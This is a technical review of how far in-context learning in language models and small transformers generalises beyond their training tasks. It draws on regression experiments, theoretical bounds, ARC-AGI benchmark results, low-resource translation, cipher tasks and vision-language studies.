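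Choosing the demonstrations most similar to the query can leave out a necessary part, because the most similar ones often resemble each other. In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) used a small trained model to predict the structure of the answer, then picked demonstrations that together covered as much of it as possible. On requests that combined calendar events with an organisation's staff structure, this raised the accuracy of Codex, then OpenAI's code model, from 50.3% to 73.5%.

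In that test, however, the pool of examples included 32 requests that combined the two subjects. Without them, the method scored 0.3%, because the small model couldn't predict structures it had never encountered. Choosing examples to cover the words of the query instead scored 35.3%, and choosing them to cover the structure of the correct answer, which a user wouldn't know, scored 40.7%. Adding eight combined requests to the pool raised the 40.7% to 77.3%. Examples of the separate parts were therefore enough for some queries, but many more succeeded when the pool also included a few examples of how the parts fit together.

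An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, used demonstrations that contained nearly every word a query needed. The strongest of six GPT models averaged 60.9% under this condition, and 75.6% when the demonstrations also resembled the query in grammatical structure. It did much worse on deeply nested phrases, such as a girl beside a chair in a house beside a road, where accuracy rose only from 12.3% to 26.0%. The available examples had at most three levels of nesting, while the queries had up to 13. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a similar limit in a model that reasons in its internal values instead of in text. The model put none of 24 eight-item sequences in order when the demonstrations were all shorter.

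The GPT models also relied on familiar words. In the original test, "cat" became "CAT" in the output. When An and colleagues replaced the output words with random letters, such as "MXR" for "CAT", accuracy dropped sharply, and the models made more mistakes even in the placement of brackets and commas. In Bayesian terms, writing a word in capitals has a high prior, so one demonstration is enough to identify it, but the models have to learn a link between "cat" and "MXR" from the prompt.

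Demonstrating steps separately can even make a model worse at combining them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on pairs of simple operations marked by symbols. For example, an asterisk might mean "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign "swap the two words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". More demonstrations of the combined task improved accuracy on it, but more demonstrations of the separate operations usually lowered it. Going from two to 30 demonstrations of each operation lowered Llama 13B's average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

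The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more demonstrations of an operation. The Bayesian account would predict this if the models treated each demonstration as evidence about the whole task, so that thirty examples of finding opposites would be evidence that the task is only to find opposites.

The remedy is to show where each operation belongs in the sequence. Liu and colleagues numbered the steps in every demonstration and put question marks in place of the missing ones, so that an example of swapping appeared as the second half of a longer procedure. They gave the models 30 demonstrations of each operation and two of the combination. Average accuracy across the 12 models was 63.6% with plain demonstrations, 66.7% when the two combined demonstrations included the intermediate result, and 73.4% with numbered steps.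 Llama 3.3 70B, one of the newer models tested, gained about as much from the intermediate results as from numbered steps. Its accuracy was 77.2% with plain demonstrations, 92.2% with intermediate results, and 91.3% with numbered steps.

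## Whether small transformers learn tasks outside their training tasks

Researchers usually have to guess whether a task lies outside a large language model's training data. When they train small transformers on artificial data, they write the program that generates every training prompt, so they know exactly which rules could occur in training. In these experiments, some transformers handled rules from a region that training had left out, while others answered as if every new rule had the same form as the ones in training.

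### Training on a family of functions

The usual set-up comes from Garg and colleagues, who train a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on a function family, which is a set of rules of the same form. One example is the set of all linear rules with 20 inputs. Each of these rules multiplies every input by its own coefficient and adds the results, and the 20 coefficients together are called w. For every training prompt, a program draws a new w and new inputs from bell curves and computes the outputs. The transformer learns to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it, and it never sees any text.

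The natural comparison is least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the total squared error. With 20 demonstrations and no noise, least squares finds w exactly, because it has 20 equations for 20 unknowns. With the same number of demonstrations, the transformer's error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The transformer did almost as well after training on only 10,000 different rules, each used many times, so training didn't have to cover anything close to every rule.

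But a bell curve gives some probability to every range of coefficients, so no linear rule is strictly outside this training distribution. Random draws would reach even the size of the tripled coefficients that the model handled well about once in 10²⁷ attempts. To test a rule that is strictly outside the distribution, researchers have to limit the training coefficients or switch to another family of rules.

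### Changes in the inputs

Transformers trained on linear rules perform less well when the inputs change. In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) trained transformers on linear rules with ten inputs centred on zero, then shifted the centre of every input. Accuracy declined gradually with a shift of two standard deviations, but with a shift of four the models no longer learned from the demonstrations.

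Least squares would still have worked after either change, since the rule was still linear. The transformers had therefore learned something that matches least squares on ordinary prompts but not everywhere. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz prove that least squares is the best possible model for the training prompts when the outputs contain no noise. But training hardly penalises a model for departing from least squares on prompts that almost never occur, so its behaviour on those prompts depends on its architecture and the optimisation procedure. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also found that a model's ranking on ordinary prompts didn't predict its ranking on shifted ones.

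More varied training inputs helped the larger, nonlinear transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested, but the one-layer transformer they analysed still failed after training on inputs of many sizes. It has only one stored constant to correct for them.

### Fitting an old family to a new rule

The clearest negative results come from testing models on a different family of rules from the one they were trained on. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one GPT-2-type transformer on linear rules, another on quadratic rules (which square each input before multiplying it by its coefficient), and a third on rules computed by small two-layer neural networks. They then gave each model demonstrations from the other two families.

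For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary model from the training family to the same demonstrations. For the transformer trained on linear rules, they fitted a linear model, even when the demonstrations came from a quadratic rule. As the number of demonstrations grew, the transformer's error approached that of the ordinary model. The transformer was using the demonstrations only to find the best rule of the kind it was trained on.

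Both the linear and the quadratic transformer also did especially badly on new families when the prompt contained exactly 20 demonstrations. A rule with 20 coefficients can pass through any 20 points, but it may need extreme coefficients, which cause large errors on other points. With more demonstrations, an exact fit is no longer possible and the coefficients become less extreme. Linear regression is known for this spike in error, so seeing it on quadratic data is good evidence that the linear transformer was still doing linear regression.

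Intermediate demonstrations close to the query can make an answer nearly right even when the rule behind it is wrong. Suppose the true rule is y = x², but the model can only fit rules of the form y = wx. Given the demonstrations 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, the best fit is w = 2.57, which gives 10.3 for x = 4 instead of 16. Given 3.8 → 14.44 and 3.9 → 15.21, the best fit is w = 3.85, which gives 15.4. But for x = 8 the same w gives 30.8 instead of 64. A real transformer might not improve even at x = 4, because bunching the demonstrations together also changes the inputs.

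Wang and colleagues found that increasing the number of linear training rules to about a million did not improve performance on quadratic rules or neural networks. According to earlier work they cite, transformers trained on more than about 16,000 to 33,000 linear rules can handle other linear rules drawn from the same normal distribution.

A transformer trained on all three families did about as well on four new ones, including cubic and square-root rules, as the best single-family transformer. The best was always the one trained on neural networks, probably because neural networks can approximate many other functions. Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that a model favours the training rule that best fits the demonstrations. As written, the theorem's assumptions can't hold for rules with more than one input, because they require a matrix's smallest eigenvalue to be at least 1, but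 for such rules it must be 0. Their experiments do show the preference, though.

### New labels for a familiar rule

Wang and colleagues also suggest how large language models can handle arbitrary labels, as they did in Pan and colleagues' experiments. If "foo" stands for positive reviews and "bar" for negative ones, a model can classify the review as positive or negative as usual, find a demonstration whose review has the same sentiment, and copy its label.

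Wang and colleagues built an artificial version of this task. A linear rule sorts the inputs into groups, and each group has an arbitrary label that appears in the prompt. Of three transformers trained with increasingly wide ranges of labels, only the one with the widest range could use labels absent from its training. When they replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, this model did no better than the others, even though the correct label was almost always in the prompt. The model had to select which demonstration to copy the label from, but it had learned to identify similar inputs only by linear rules.

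They found signs of the same limitation in Llama 3 8B, an open language model from 2024. In one test, the model had to answer a familiar question but spell the answer backwards. If the task is to name opposites, "hot" should become "dloc", which is "cold" reversed. Llama more often reversed the word in the question, which here would give "toh". Reversing a given word is probably more common in training text than finding an answer and then reversing it.

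A second test used a rule that Llama had almost certainly never seen. Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary into ten groups by applying random coefficients to the first 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each token in Llama. Llama's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten token-label pairs, so that it only had to copy the right label.

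To check that the task wasn't too hard, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on it, and that model succeeded. But the comparison is unequal, because GPT-2 worked with 20 numbers per token, while Llama would have had to discover which 30 of 4,096 mattered. Wang and colleagues also describe GPT-2 as succeeding with coefficients from its training. A person reading Llama's prompt would see unrelated words in ten arbitrary groups and would probably do no better. So the test shows that demonstrations didn't teach Llama an arbitrary function of its own internal numbers, but it provides little evidence about new rules that depend on what words mean.

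### From part of a sphere to all of it

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a case in which transformers do learn rules outside the ones they were trained on. Each rule was linear, with ten coefficients whose overall size was fixed, so it can be treated as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The angle between two points measures how similar the rules are. At 0 degrees the rules are identical, at 90 degrees they are unrelated, and at 180 degrees they give the same outputs with opposite signs.

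The training rules came from a cap around one pole of the sphere. On a globe, a cap with a half-angle of 90 degrees around the North Pole is the northern hemisphere, and one of 120 degrees reaches 30 degrees south. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers on caps with half-angles from 15 to 180 degrees, in steps of 15. They then tested each transformer with 50 demonstrations per prompt on rules from all over the sphere, including rules 175 degrees from the pole.

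Transformers trained on small caps did well on new rules inside the cap and worse outside it. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere. With noisy outputs, this happened at about 135 degrees. The caps grew in steps of 15 degrees, so both thresholds are uncertain by about that much.

A cap of 120 degrees sounds like two thirds of the sphere, but in ten dimensions it is far more, because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. The share follows from integrating sin⁸θ, which is proportional to the amount of surface at angle θ from the pole:

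| Half-angle of the cap | Share of an ordinary sphere | Share of a sphere in ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 14.6% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 62.9% | 77.9% |
| 120° | 75% | 94.1% |
| 135° | 85.4% | 99.3% |

So the successful transformers had trained on a region containing about 94% of all the rules, or 99% in the noisy case. A rule picked at random from the sphere would probably have come from that region anyway, which makes the result much less dramatic than "generalising to the whole space from a part of it" suggests.

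The remaining 6% is still a real test because it forms one large gap rather than being scattered among the training rules. A rule 175 degrees from the pole is 55 degrees from the nearest training rule. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap gives zero prior probability to every rule outside the cap, so it can only average rules inside it. For a rule at 175 degrees, any such average has a squared error of at least about 0.25, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Goddard and colleagues' transformers had far lower errors than 0.25, so they can't have been choosing among their training rules or averaging them.

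The threshold also doesn't seem to depend on the share of the sphere's surface that the cap covers. In three dimensions it was again near 120 degrees, although a cap of that size covers only 75% of the sphere. Transformers with two, three and ten layers also had the same threshold. Even caps of 45 degrees, which cover under 1% of the sphere in ten dimensions, led to some success outside the cap, though much less than the large caps did.

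Distance in degrees can exaggerate how much a rule differs from the training rules. A rule at 175 degrees is the negative of a rule at 5 degrees, which is close to the centre of the training cap. For any cap of 90 degrees or more, every rule outside the cap is the negative of a training rule. A transformer that had learned to flip the sign of its answer when all the demonstrated outputs change sign could therefore handle the rules outside the cap. But sign-flipping can't be the whole explanation, or the threshold would probably have been at 90 degrees.

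Goddard and colleagues also tested interpolation between tasks directly, by training a transformer on a fixed list of rules and then testing it on rules along the arc between two of them. With a short list, the transformer did about as well as a method that picks the best-fitting rule on the list. With a longer list, it did better, so it was producing rules between those on the list. Handling rules far outside the cap required a wide cap as well as a longer list.

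When the prompt contained only a few demonstrations, transformers trained on small caps beat least squares on rules from their own cap, because their predictions could rely on the rule being similar to those in training. Transformers trained on large caps learned a more general method, so they lacked this advantage and performed much like least squares.

*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports that transformers depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor when the rules change. The departure was smaller when training included more rules or when the change was mild. The authors attribute the departure to statistical shortcuts that work on the training rules, and say that more varied training removes some of them.

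### New members and new families

These findings are compatible because Goddard and colleagues tested new members of a family, while Wang and colleagues tested new families. Least squares is the correct way to answer a query after enough noiseless demonstrations of any linear rule, whether the rule is inside the cap or outside it. A transformer that has learned least squares from a large cap can apply it to the rest of the sphere. Goddard and colleagues accordingly describe their test as a special kind of covariate shift, in which the prompts change but the right answer to a given prompt doesn't.

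A transformer trained only on linear rules learns the wrong procedure for quadratic ones. Any 20 demonstrations of a quadratic rule fit some linear rule exactly, so they give no evidence that the rule isn't linear. From the 21st demonstration on, no linear rule fits, and a careful statistician would look for another kind of rule. Training didn't require the transformer to learn to do this, because every prompt came from a linear rule.

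Whether a family of rules is new to a model depends on how broad its training family was. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on small neural networks could also learn linear rules, although it had not trained on them specifically. Such networks can represent any linear rule exactly, so linear rules are unusual members of the training family. The transformer needed more demonstrations than least squares, which makes no errors with 20 or more. The transformer's error was 0.34 with 20 demonstrations, 0.05 with 50 and 0.01 with 100. Broader training lets a model fit more kinds of rule, but the model then needs more demonstrations to rule out the alternatives.

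Goddard and colleagues also found these transitions when the rules were small neural networks with 12 parameters instead of linear functions. The transitions appeared at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the parameters were drawn. But the test rules were still networks of the same form as the training rules. Goddard and colleagues also cite work by others in which transformers failed on new linear rules at right angles to all the training rules, so being linear is not enough on its own.

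### What theory guarantees

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that last failure mathematically in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They analyse a one-layer transformer with linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of the prompt. Suppose some training rules use only the first and second inputs and others use only the first and third. A rule that uses the second and third together, such as y = x₂ + x₃, never occurs in training. But it is in the span of the training rules, meaning it is a linear combination of them, and the fully trained model can learn it from demonstrations. A rule that uses a fourth input is outside the span, and the model's error grows with the angle between the new rule and the span.

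This is a precise version of success with a zero prior, and it supports the idea of interpolating between tasks. It explains why a cap can be enough, since even a small cap contains ten rules that together span all ten dimensions. It doesn't explain the threshold of 120 degrees, because its training rules come from flat subspaces, not caps. The proof assumes linear rules and inputs with a bell-shaped distribution. Kwon and colleagues report similar behaviour in experiments with nonlinear transformers and nonlinear rules, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

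Other guarantees apply to a much wider range of rules but stay inside the pretraining support. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study smooth functions of many shapes and prove a bound of this form:

excess error ≤ 4R × √((χ² + 1) × E) + 2 × (error of the ideal predictor)

R is a limit on the size of the true function's values. E measures how far the transformer falls short of the ideal Bayesian predictor on training-like tasks, and χ² measures how much the mix of tasks has changed. If all the test tasks are of a kind that made up one in a thousand training tasks, χ² + 1 is 1,000 and its square root is about 32. An E a thousand times smaller would cancel this out. In principle, more training and a larger model can therefore make up for any finite shift, but Ma and colleagues don't calculate how large the model would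 have to be.

The last term depends on the number of demonstrations and the smoothness of the function. For functions of five inputs, halving this error takes about 4.8 times as many demonstrations at a smoothness of 2 and 3.1 times as many at a smoothness of 4. Ma and colleagues also prove that even a method designed with full knowledge of the test tasks couldn't improve faster. But like the earlier bound for rare tasks, this one gives no guarantee outside the pretraining support.

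*Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) proves robustness for a class of transformers with linear attention under a similar condition. The ratio between two probabilities can become arbitrarily large in rare cases, but its averages must stay finite. This condition still excludes cases that had zero probability in training.

In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact error of a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, the standard kind, when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Every input is one of K vectors at right angles to one another, and the prompt contains a demonstration of each, including the query's own. The correct answer is therefore always in the prompt, and the transformer only has to find the matching demonstration and copy its output. After training it does this well,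 but if the test vectors are at right angles to all the training vectors, it gives every demonstration equal weight. With K = 10, its error is then 90% of what it would be if it always answered zero.

The formula also implies that the transformer can fail at interpolation. Suppose one of the test vectors points exactly midway between all the training vectors, and the other test vectors lie in the same space. For a query with the midway vector, the formula again gives every demonstration equal weight, so the transformer does as badly as it would with completely unrelated vectors. This happens because the transformer learned to tell the training vectors apart, and the midway vector is equally close to all of them.

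### From regression to language

The experiments show that training can give a transformer a procedure that works on rules with zero probability in training. They also show a failure that more demonstrations don't fix, in which the model converges on the best rule of the wrong kind. Neither result depends on anything specific to numbers, so both could occur in language models.

These thresholds can't be applied to language models, however, because there is no agreed way to measure the angle between language tasks and no known list of task families. Nobody can say whether a language model has trained on the equivalent of a 45-degree cap or a 120-degree one. The library's date rule could belong to a familiar family or a new one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, arguing that a language model that succeeds at a task that looks new, such as identifying the author of a private message,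 may have trained on similar tasks.

Language models can also write out a guess about the rule and check it against the demonstrations, whereas a regression transformer has to produce its answer in a single pass. Ma and colleagues gave ChatGPT the pairs "Cat → 10" and "Fish → 25" and asked for the number for "Bird". ChatGPT replied that two examples weren't enough to determine the rule. After two more pairs, it found that the number of letters times the first letter's position in the alphabet, plus one, fitted all four, and answered 9. This is a single example, and every step of the rule is familiar, so it is closer to combining known steps than to learning a new family of rules. But ChatGPT's first reply did recognize that more than one rule could fit the demonstrations, which the transformers trained only on linear rules had no way to express.

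## Large language models on tasks designed to be new

Most researchers cannot control a large language model's training data, so they try to design tasks that are unlikely to appear in it. Some write new puzzles. Others use a language that almost nobody writes, scramble ordinary text with an invented code, or edit pictures until they contradict what a model has learned about the world. Each method rules out some kinds of earlier exposure but not others.

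### A new rule for every puzzle

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and put each one into a hole of the same shape.

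The pairs are demonstrations, and without them a grid has no right answer, because the answer depends on the rule they show. So there is no meaningful zero-shot score to compare with. But a model that solves most of these puzzles must be using the demonstrations, since ten colours can fill even a 10 × 10 grid in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, far too many for random guessing to work.

To make the puzzles new, the designers compared all the candidate puzzles and removed overlaps wherever one program could probably have solved two of them. They put newly written puzzles into the hidden test sets first. They also tested the puzzles on 407 people, and each puzzle in the final test sets was solved by at least two of them.

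In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. The same model scored 53% on the older ARC-AGI-1, which has the same format but simpler rules. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most of the older puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning. Brute-force search can also solve many of them. The entries in a 2020 competition together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, and most of the successful entries worked by searching through huge numbers of small programs.

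Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by late 2025, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. GPT-5.6 passed 90% in July 2026, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, as cited in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The puzzles gave o3 and Astra the same kind of demonstrations. People could already solve the puzzles in 2025, so the demonstrations contained enough information to find the rule. o3 failed to find it, but Astra, a newer model, can find it from the same few pairs. Whether demonstrations bring a query within a model's competence therefore depends at least as much on the model as on the demonstrations.

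### Why the scores rose

The rise has at least two possible causes apart from a better general ability to infer rules. One is training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could work. A developer has a model write and solve new puzzles in the ARC format, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, a hidden puzzle that nobody has seen before may still be similar to several that the model has trained on. In the regression experiments, this would correspond to a training cap that covers nearly the whole sphere.

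The foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its main published evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns those colours to the digits 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently learned the format well. This makes it hard to call the puzzles out-of-distribution, though it doesn't prove that the model had been trained on similar rules.

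*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that four competition teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles, with a best score of 91.25%, up from 24% the year before. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for these scores, because model developers have no access to the private set and the winning programs can run offline. But keeping the test set secret does not prevent practice on puzzles of the same type.

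The other possible cause is longer reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although they received the same demonstrations. In late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000, with the same demonstrations in both cases.

These causes are hard to separate because developers train reasoning models by rewarding them for solving problems, which may include puzzles like these. To separate them, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without ARC-like puzzles, then test each with and without long reasoning.

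ARC-AGI-3 partly tests whether skill with grid pairs carries over to a different format. It replaces the pairs with small games whose rules and goals the player must discover by acting. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on it, despite scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. This might mean that its skill with grid pairs was narrow. But the games also require exploration and planning, and the scoring penalises wasted moves, so the comparison is weak evidence about demonstrations in particular. The gap also closed quickly. By December, Faisal was reporting 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a test set-up adapted to the model.

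### Training on the demonstrations

Before the recent models, the most successful entries in the ARC competitions used test-time training, which changes the model's weights for each new puzzle. Their results show how much more a model can sometimes learn from the same examples this way than through in-context learning.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. If a puzzle has three demonstrations, the procedure treats one as the query, hides its output, and trains the model to produce that output given the other two. It repeats this for each demonstration, and makes more training examples by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. The training adjusts a small set of extra weights, which the procedure discards before the next puzzle.

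With training on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 53.0% on the public ARC-AGI-1 validation puzzles. Accuracy was up to six times that of fine-tuned models without this step. ARC puzzles are unusual because simply rotating a grid gives a new example. The result on BIG-Bench Hard, the collection of language tasks on which Self-ICL was tested, is more informative. Accuracy there was 50.5% with ten demonstrations in the prompt, and training on those demonstrations raised it to 57.8%.

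So the frozen model did not use all the information in its demonstrations. The 7.3 points are a rough measure of how much it missed, although test-time training also uses much more computation on each task.

The team that won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 combined test-time training with a large supply of synthetic puzzles, but its 4-billion-parameter model solved only 24% of the competition's puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the model cost $0.20 per puzzle, about a tenth as much as Opus 4.5, which solved 37.6%.

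### A language with fewer than 200 speakers

A rare language is new to a model simply because hardly any text in it exists. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and about 400 sentences with translations.

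The translations were scored from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a human one. The best model tested in 2023 scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person. Without the materials, its translations were essentially random, so this is one of the clearest cases of a prompt bringing queries within a model's competence.

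A grammar book contains explanations of how the language works and many example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that when the book was in the prompt, nearly all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which do appear in models' training data. The researchers also fine-tuned a small conventional translation model on the parallel sentences, and it did about as well as a large language model with the book.

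This result supports the use of demonstrations but counts somewhat against the idea that a model can study a grammar as a linguist would. It also suggests that the demonstrations helped at least partly by supplying vocabulary. Like the library's date rule, the Kalamang word for "canoe" has to come from the prompt, and a model that finds the right words and puts them in a plausible order will already score fairly well on chrF. A translation score doesn't show how much of the grammar the model worked out from the demonstrations.

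### Invented codes and formal rules

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) makes familiar text unfamiliar by replacing some of the words in ordinary tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, with unrelated ones. In one version, the replacements follow a fixed code, so if "dull" becomes "carpet" in one demonstration, it becomes "carpet" everywhere, and no other word does. In the comparison version, the replacements are inconsistent, so there is no code to decipher.

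The two versions look equally garbled. In either one, a model can often get the answer from the words that remain and can learn the answer format, but only the fixed code lets it learn from the demonstrations what "carpet" stands for. The difference in accuracy between the two therefore isolates learning from the prompt much better than a comparison with a zero-shot score would.

Across four datasets and six models, accuracy was consistently but only slightly higher with the fixed code. Models learned something about a code that can't have been in their training data, but this learning accounted for only a little of their performance on these tasks.

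In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) instead used programs to generate problems from formal rules. One such problem, parity, is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. The rule is well known, but because a program generates the strings, the experimenter can make the test strings differ from the demonstrations by a chosen amount.

As demonstrations were added, accuracy improved and the choice of model and the wording of the instructions mattered less, as one would expect if the models were learning from the demonstrations. But accuracy fell when the test strings came from a different distribution, especially with chain-of-thought prompting, and it varied widely between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real form of learning but generalises poorly, because the models pick up regularities in the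 prompt that may not be part of the rule. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. A current reasoning model could count the ones in a string or write a program to do it, so the results are better evidence of how demonstrations affected those models than of what models can do now.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

Fang's small gap might partly reflect how little a short prompt can teach. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro prompts containing hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. In one test, they rearranged the labels of a sentiment task, so that negative statements had a label that normally means something else. The model tended to fall back on the labels' usual meanings when it saw only a few demonstrations, but with many it came close to its accuracy on the normal labels.

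Another of their tests came closer to using a truly new rule. A randomly generated linear rule sorted lists of up to 64 numbers into two groups. With enough demonstrations, Gemini was almost as accurate as a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new list the label of the most similar lists already seen. All the numbers in this test were written in the prompt, whereas Llama 3 8B had stayed near chance on a random rule over its own internal numbers.

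Gemini could have matched the nearest-neighbour method without finding the linear rule, by comparing the query with the demonstrations and copying the labels of the closest ones. That would still be learning from the prompt, but it would work only for queries near the demonstrations.

Many demonstrations can also help even without their answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that long lists of problems without solutions could improve performance on reasoning tasks. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such lists could help even on an unseen task if training leaves only a few plausible rules for such problems. This complication doesn't affect the randomly generated rule, because the lists of numbers alone reveal nothing about how to sort them.

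### Pictures that contradict what a model expects

A model sometimes fails on an unusual input because it gives the usual answer without using the evidence in that input. For example, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) may answer that a peacock has two legs when the image shows three. The model may be unable to count the legs, or its knowledge of peacocks may override the evidence in the image.

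*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested demonstrations on pictures that an image generator had edited to make the usual answer wrong. Animals got extra legs or the wrong colour, stop signs became diamonds, and objects faced up or down or stood in odd places relative to each other. Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the 510 of 936 edited pictures that both people labelled with that answer. The ordinary pictures used for comparison came from the same image generator, so that a model couldn't tell the two kinds apart by style.

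The demonstrations were other pictures from the same task with their correct answers. In each set, Wang and colleagues included every answer about equally often, so a model couldn't gain by repeating the most common one. They also used equal numbers of edited and ordinary pictures where possible. They tested ten such sets for each task and number of demonstrations, with the models' extended reasoning turned off.

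If demonstrations only taught the answer format, they should help equally on both kinds of picture. Here are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when two Qwen3-VL models went from no demonstrations to 16:

| Task | 32B, edited | 32B, ordinary | 235B, edited | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
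| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The gains are almost entirely on the edited pictures. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the models already did very well on ordinary colours and shapes. But the smaller of the two models didn't improve much on ordinary pictures overall, even though it started at 86.9% and could have gained 13 points.

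The exact size of the effect is less certain. The paper reports gains on edited pictures of 15.1 points for the 32B model and 27.2 for the 235B model, but averaging the rows above, weighted by the number of pictures, gives 17.6 and 22.6. The pattern is the same either way. Among models of about 30 billion parameters from other families, Qwen3.5 27B improved from 44.1% to 74.5% on all pictures and Gemma-4 31B from 75.2% to 86.6%. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and shuffling the labels in their demonstrations made little difference, so they probably learned little beyond the format.

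The largest gain in the table, on direction, may not mean that the model looks at the pictures more carefully. Only the edited pictures had "up" or "down" as the right answer. Given a caption but no picture, the 32B model was right on 42.1% of ordinary cases and 2.7% of edited ones, so it hardly ever guessed "up" or "down". Demonstrations that contain these answers could just make a model more willing to give them.

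A masking experiment gives better evidence about what was going wrong. Using prompts without demonstrations, Wang and colleagues found the parts of the image that the model represented internally as, say, "peacock", and blocked the model from using them while it answered. Counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4 31B and by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less in every task. The models could therefore count legs better than their zero-shot answers suggested, and recognising the animal was interfering. With 16 demonstrations, the models also attended less to the parts that identified the animal and more to the legs.

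Demonstrations didn't improve the counting itself. On plain pictures of 8 to 16 shapes, with no animal to mislead the model, the effect varied with the number of shapes, and accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes fell below the zero-shot level. This also fits the lower accuracy on ordinary animals. Once the demonstrations have shown that the usual number of legs is often wrong, a model has to rely on counting, which is less reliable than recalling that peacocks have two legs.

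This is an example of identification, one of the four mechanisms. The demonstrations made clear that the question was about the picture, not about peacocks in general. They brought many queries about the edited pictures within the model's competence, but only where it could already recognize the answer in the picture.

### When examples leave the hypothesis unchanged

An earlier study, *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024), found that demonstrations made almost no difference against a model's prior. The study asked models to write down a rule. For instance, GPT-4o received 30 hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake, and had to state a pattern that distinguishes them. A second prompt then used that pattern to classify new reviews. Other tasks involved funny posts, unhealthy comments, chest X-rays and pictures that cause models to report objects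 that aren't there.

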